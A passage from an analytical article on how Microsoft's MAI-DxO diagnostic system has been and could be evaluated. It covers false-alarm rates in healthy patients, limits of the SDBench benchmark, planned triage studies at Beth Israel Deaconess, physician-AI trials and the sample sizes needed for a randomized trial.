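With a false alarm rate of 1%, the system is right about 99% of the 10,000 people, but 100 of the 108 people it identifies don't have the disease. If each of the 108 needs a $3,000 biopsy to check the result, the hospital spends $324,000 to find eight patients. If one biopsy in 100 causes serious bleeding, about one person will be harmed, and that person most likely didn't have the disease.

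The same system would seem much more reliable on a set of teaching cases, only because more of the patients would have the disease. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people had it, the system would find 800 of them and raise 90 false alarms, so a positive answer would be right 90% of the time.

SDBench records a false positive when an agent names the wrong disease, such as lymphoma in a patient with tuberculosis, but it cannot record the kind in the table, where the right answer is that the patient has nothing serious. The rules would also make that answer awkward to give, because the agent has no option to send the patient home with advice to return if the pain gets worse, as emergency doctors routinely do.

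The way MAI-DxO works could make false alarms more common. It looks for tests to separate its three leading diagnoses, which makes sense if one of them is probably right, but in a healthy person all three are wrong. Laboratories usually set the normal range of a blood test to include 95% of healthy people, so one healthy person in 20 gets an abnormal result. A healthy person who has 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of at least one abnormal result (1 − 0.95^20). A system that favors rare diseases might then mistake that result for a sign of one.

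Dr. Challenger might catch many of these errors, and GPT-5 certainly has the information that most tired people don't have a rare bone disease. I wouldn't assume that MAI-DxO does badly here, since nobody has measured it.

Measuring the false-alarm rate would not be expensive. MIMIC-IV-ED also contains visits that ended with the patient going home, so researchers could select people who did not come back with anything serious and run their cases through SDBench. They would need many cases, because even if MAI-DxO raised no false alarms in 300, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, and the table shows how bad that can be. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a false alarm. Running the diagnosing model on that many would cost $450 at the preprint's 15 cents per case.

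The Gatekeeper is a harder problem, because someone who goes home after an hour has had few tests, and it would have to invent nearly all the results that MAI-DxO requested. There would be almost no false alarms if the invented results were always normal, but there might be many if they included an occasional slightly raised value, as real results do. The experiment would therefore partly measure how the Gatekeeper generates results for healthy people.

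### Patients in the waiting room

Studying real patients avoids that difficulty. Microsoft has announced a prospective study with Beth Israel Deaconess, which will follow new patients instead of using old records. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO directly, physicians will assess the same patients independently, and researchers will compare the two assessments. 凤凰网 reports that the aim is to see whether the system can help with triage, the decision about who needs care first. Microsoft gave no start date, according to EconoTimes, and press reports from late October 2026 describe no results.

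Triage differs from the task SDBench tests. The nurse has a few minutes, a set of vital signs and whatever the patient says, and cannot order a biopsy. The closest thing in the preprint is the questions-only configuration of MAI-DxO. The 80% score on the emergency set is a poor guide to how the system will do at triage, because it reached that score with test results. Triage also does not always require the right diagnosis. A patient with crushing chest pain should go to the front of the queue whether the cause is a heart attack or a torn artery. Brodeur and colleagues similarly note of their own study that emergency decisions often centre on triage, immediate treatment and where to send the patient.

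The study should fill some of the gaps in SDBench. Patients will describe their symptoms in their own words, forget things, and sometimes lie. If the researchers include everyone who walks in, many patients will have minor problems such as sprained ankles and stomach bugs, and the researchers can count how often the system treats these as emergencies.

Who takes part could limit what the planned study shows. Patients have to agree to join and be well enough to talk with a computer, so the study will probably miss people who are unconscious, confused or struggling to breathe. Staff recognize most of these people as urgent anyway. It would be more worrying if the study also missed people who seem fine but are seriously ill, such as an older man with vague stomach pain and a leaking artery, because they felt too unwell to bother with it.

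Another problem is deciding who was right when the system and the physicians disagree. Suppose the physicians correctly classify 900 of 1,000 patients as urgent or not urgent, the system correctly classifies 950, and their mistakes are independent.

| | Physicians right | Physicians wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 855 | 95 |
| System wrong | 45 | 5 |

The system and the physicians disagree on 140 patients, and the system is right about 95 of those. But if the researchers treat the physicians' assessment as the correct answer, all 140 count as the system's errors, and it appears to be wrong 14% of the time even though it is better than the physicians. The researchers can avoid this by waiting to see what happened to each patient, as Brodeur's team did by reading the records of follow-up visits. It is unclear from the press reports whether Microsoft and the hospital plan to do so.

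Even with a good reference, the design compares MAI-DxO's opinion with the physicians' opinion. As long as the physicians make their decisions without MAI-DxO, the study cannot show how they would use its advice or whether patients would recover faster, wait less or die less often because of it. Withholding the advice is still sensible for a first study, because it prevents bad advice from affecting patients' care.

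*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* summarizes a randomized trial of 50 physicians in which those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians gained almost nothing from access to a model that outperformed them. In a second trial, on treatment decisions, access helped more. Physicians scored 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% without it, nearly matching GPT-4 alone when they had access. Both trials used a handful of written cases and a model that is now old, but a hospital thinking of buying MAI-DxO would want to know whether its own doctors would benefit as little as those in the first trial or as much as those in the second.

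Google is slightly ahead in testing its system, AMIE, with patients. On 9 October 2026, Beth Israel Deaconess published a feasibility study in which 98 patients chatted with AMIE by text from home and then went to an outpatient appointment. 凤凰网 reports that a physician supervised every conversation live, and that the doctor at the appointment could read the transcript or a summary beforehand. A study like this can show that patients are willing and able to use the system, but it is too small to reveal much about rare harms. A serious problem that occurs in 3% of conversations would have about a 5% chance of not appearing among 98 patients.

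Finding out whether MAI-DxO improves care would take a randomized trial in which doctors see its assessment for some patients but not others. Researchers could count missed diagnoses, return visits, unnecessary tests and deaths. The trial would have to be large, because serious mistakes are fairly rare. If emergency doctors missed a dangerous condition in 2% of patients and the system cut that to 1%, researchers would need roughly 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

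Almost everything known about these systems in emergencies also comes from one hospital. The SDBench emergency set, the studies by Brodeur, Hager and Ferber, and the planned study all use patients of Beth Israel Deaconess, a large academic centre in Boston, a city with many specialists. Its patients, notes and available tests differ from those of a small rural hospital, where Microsoft's researchers expect the greatest benefit. Adding a small rural hospital as a second study site would probably be more informative than adding another thousand patients from Boston.
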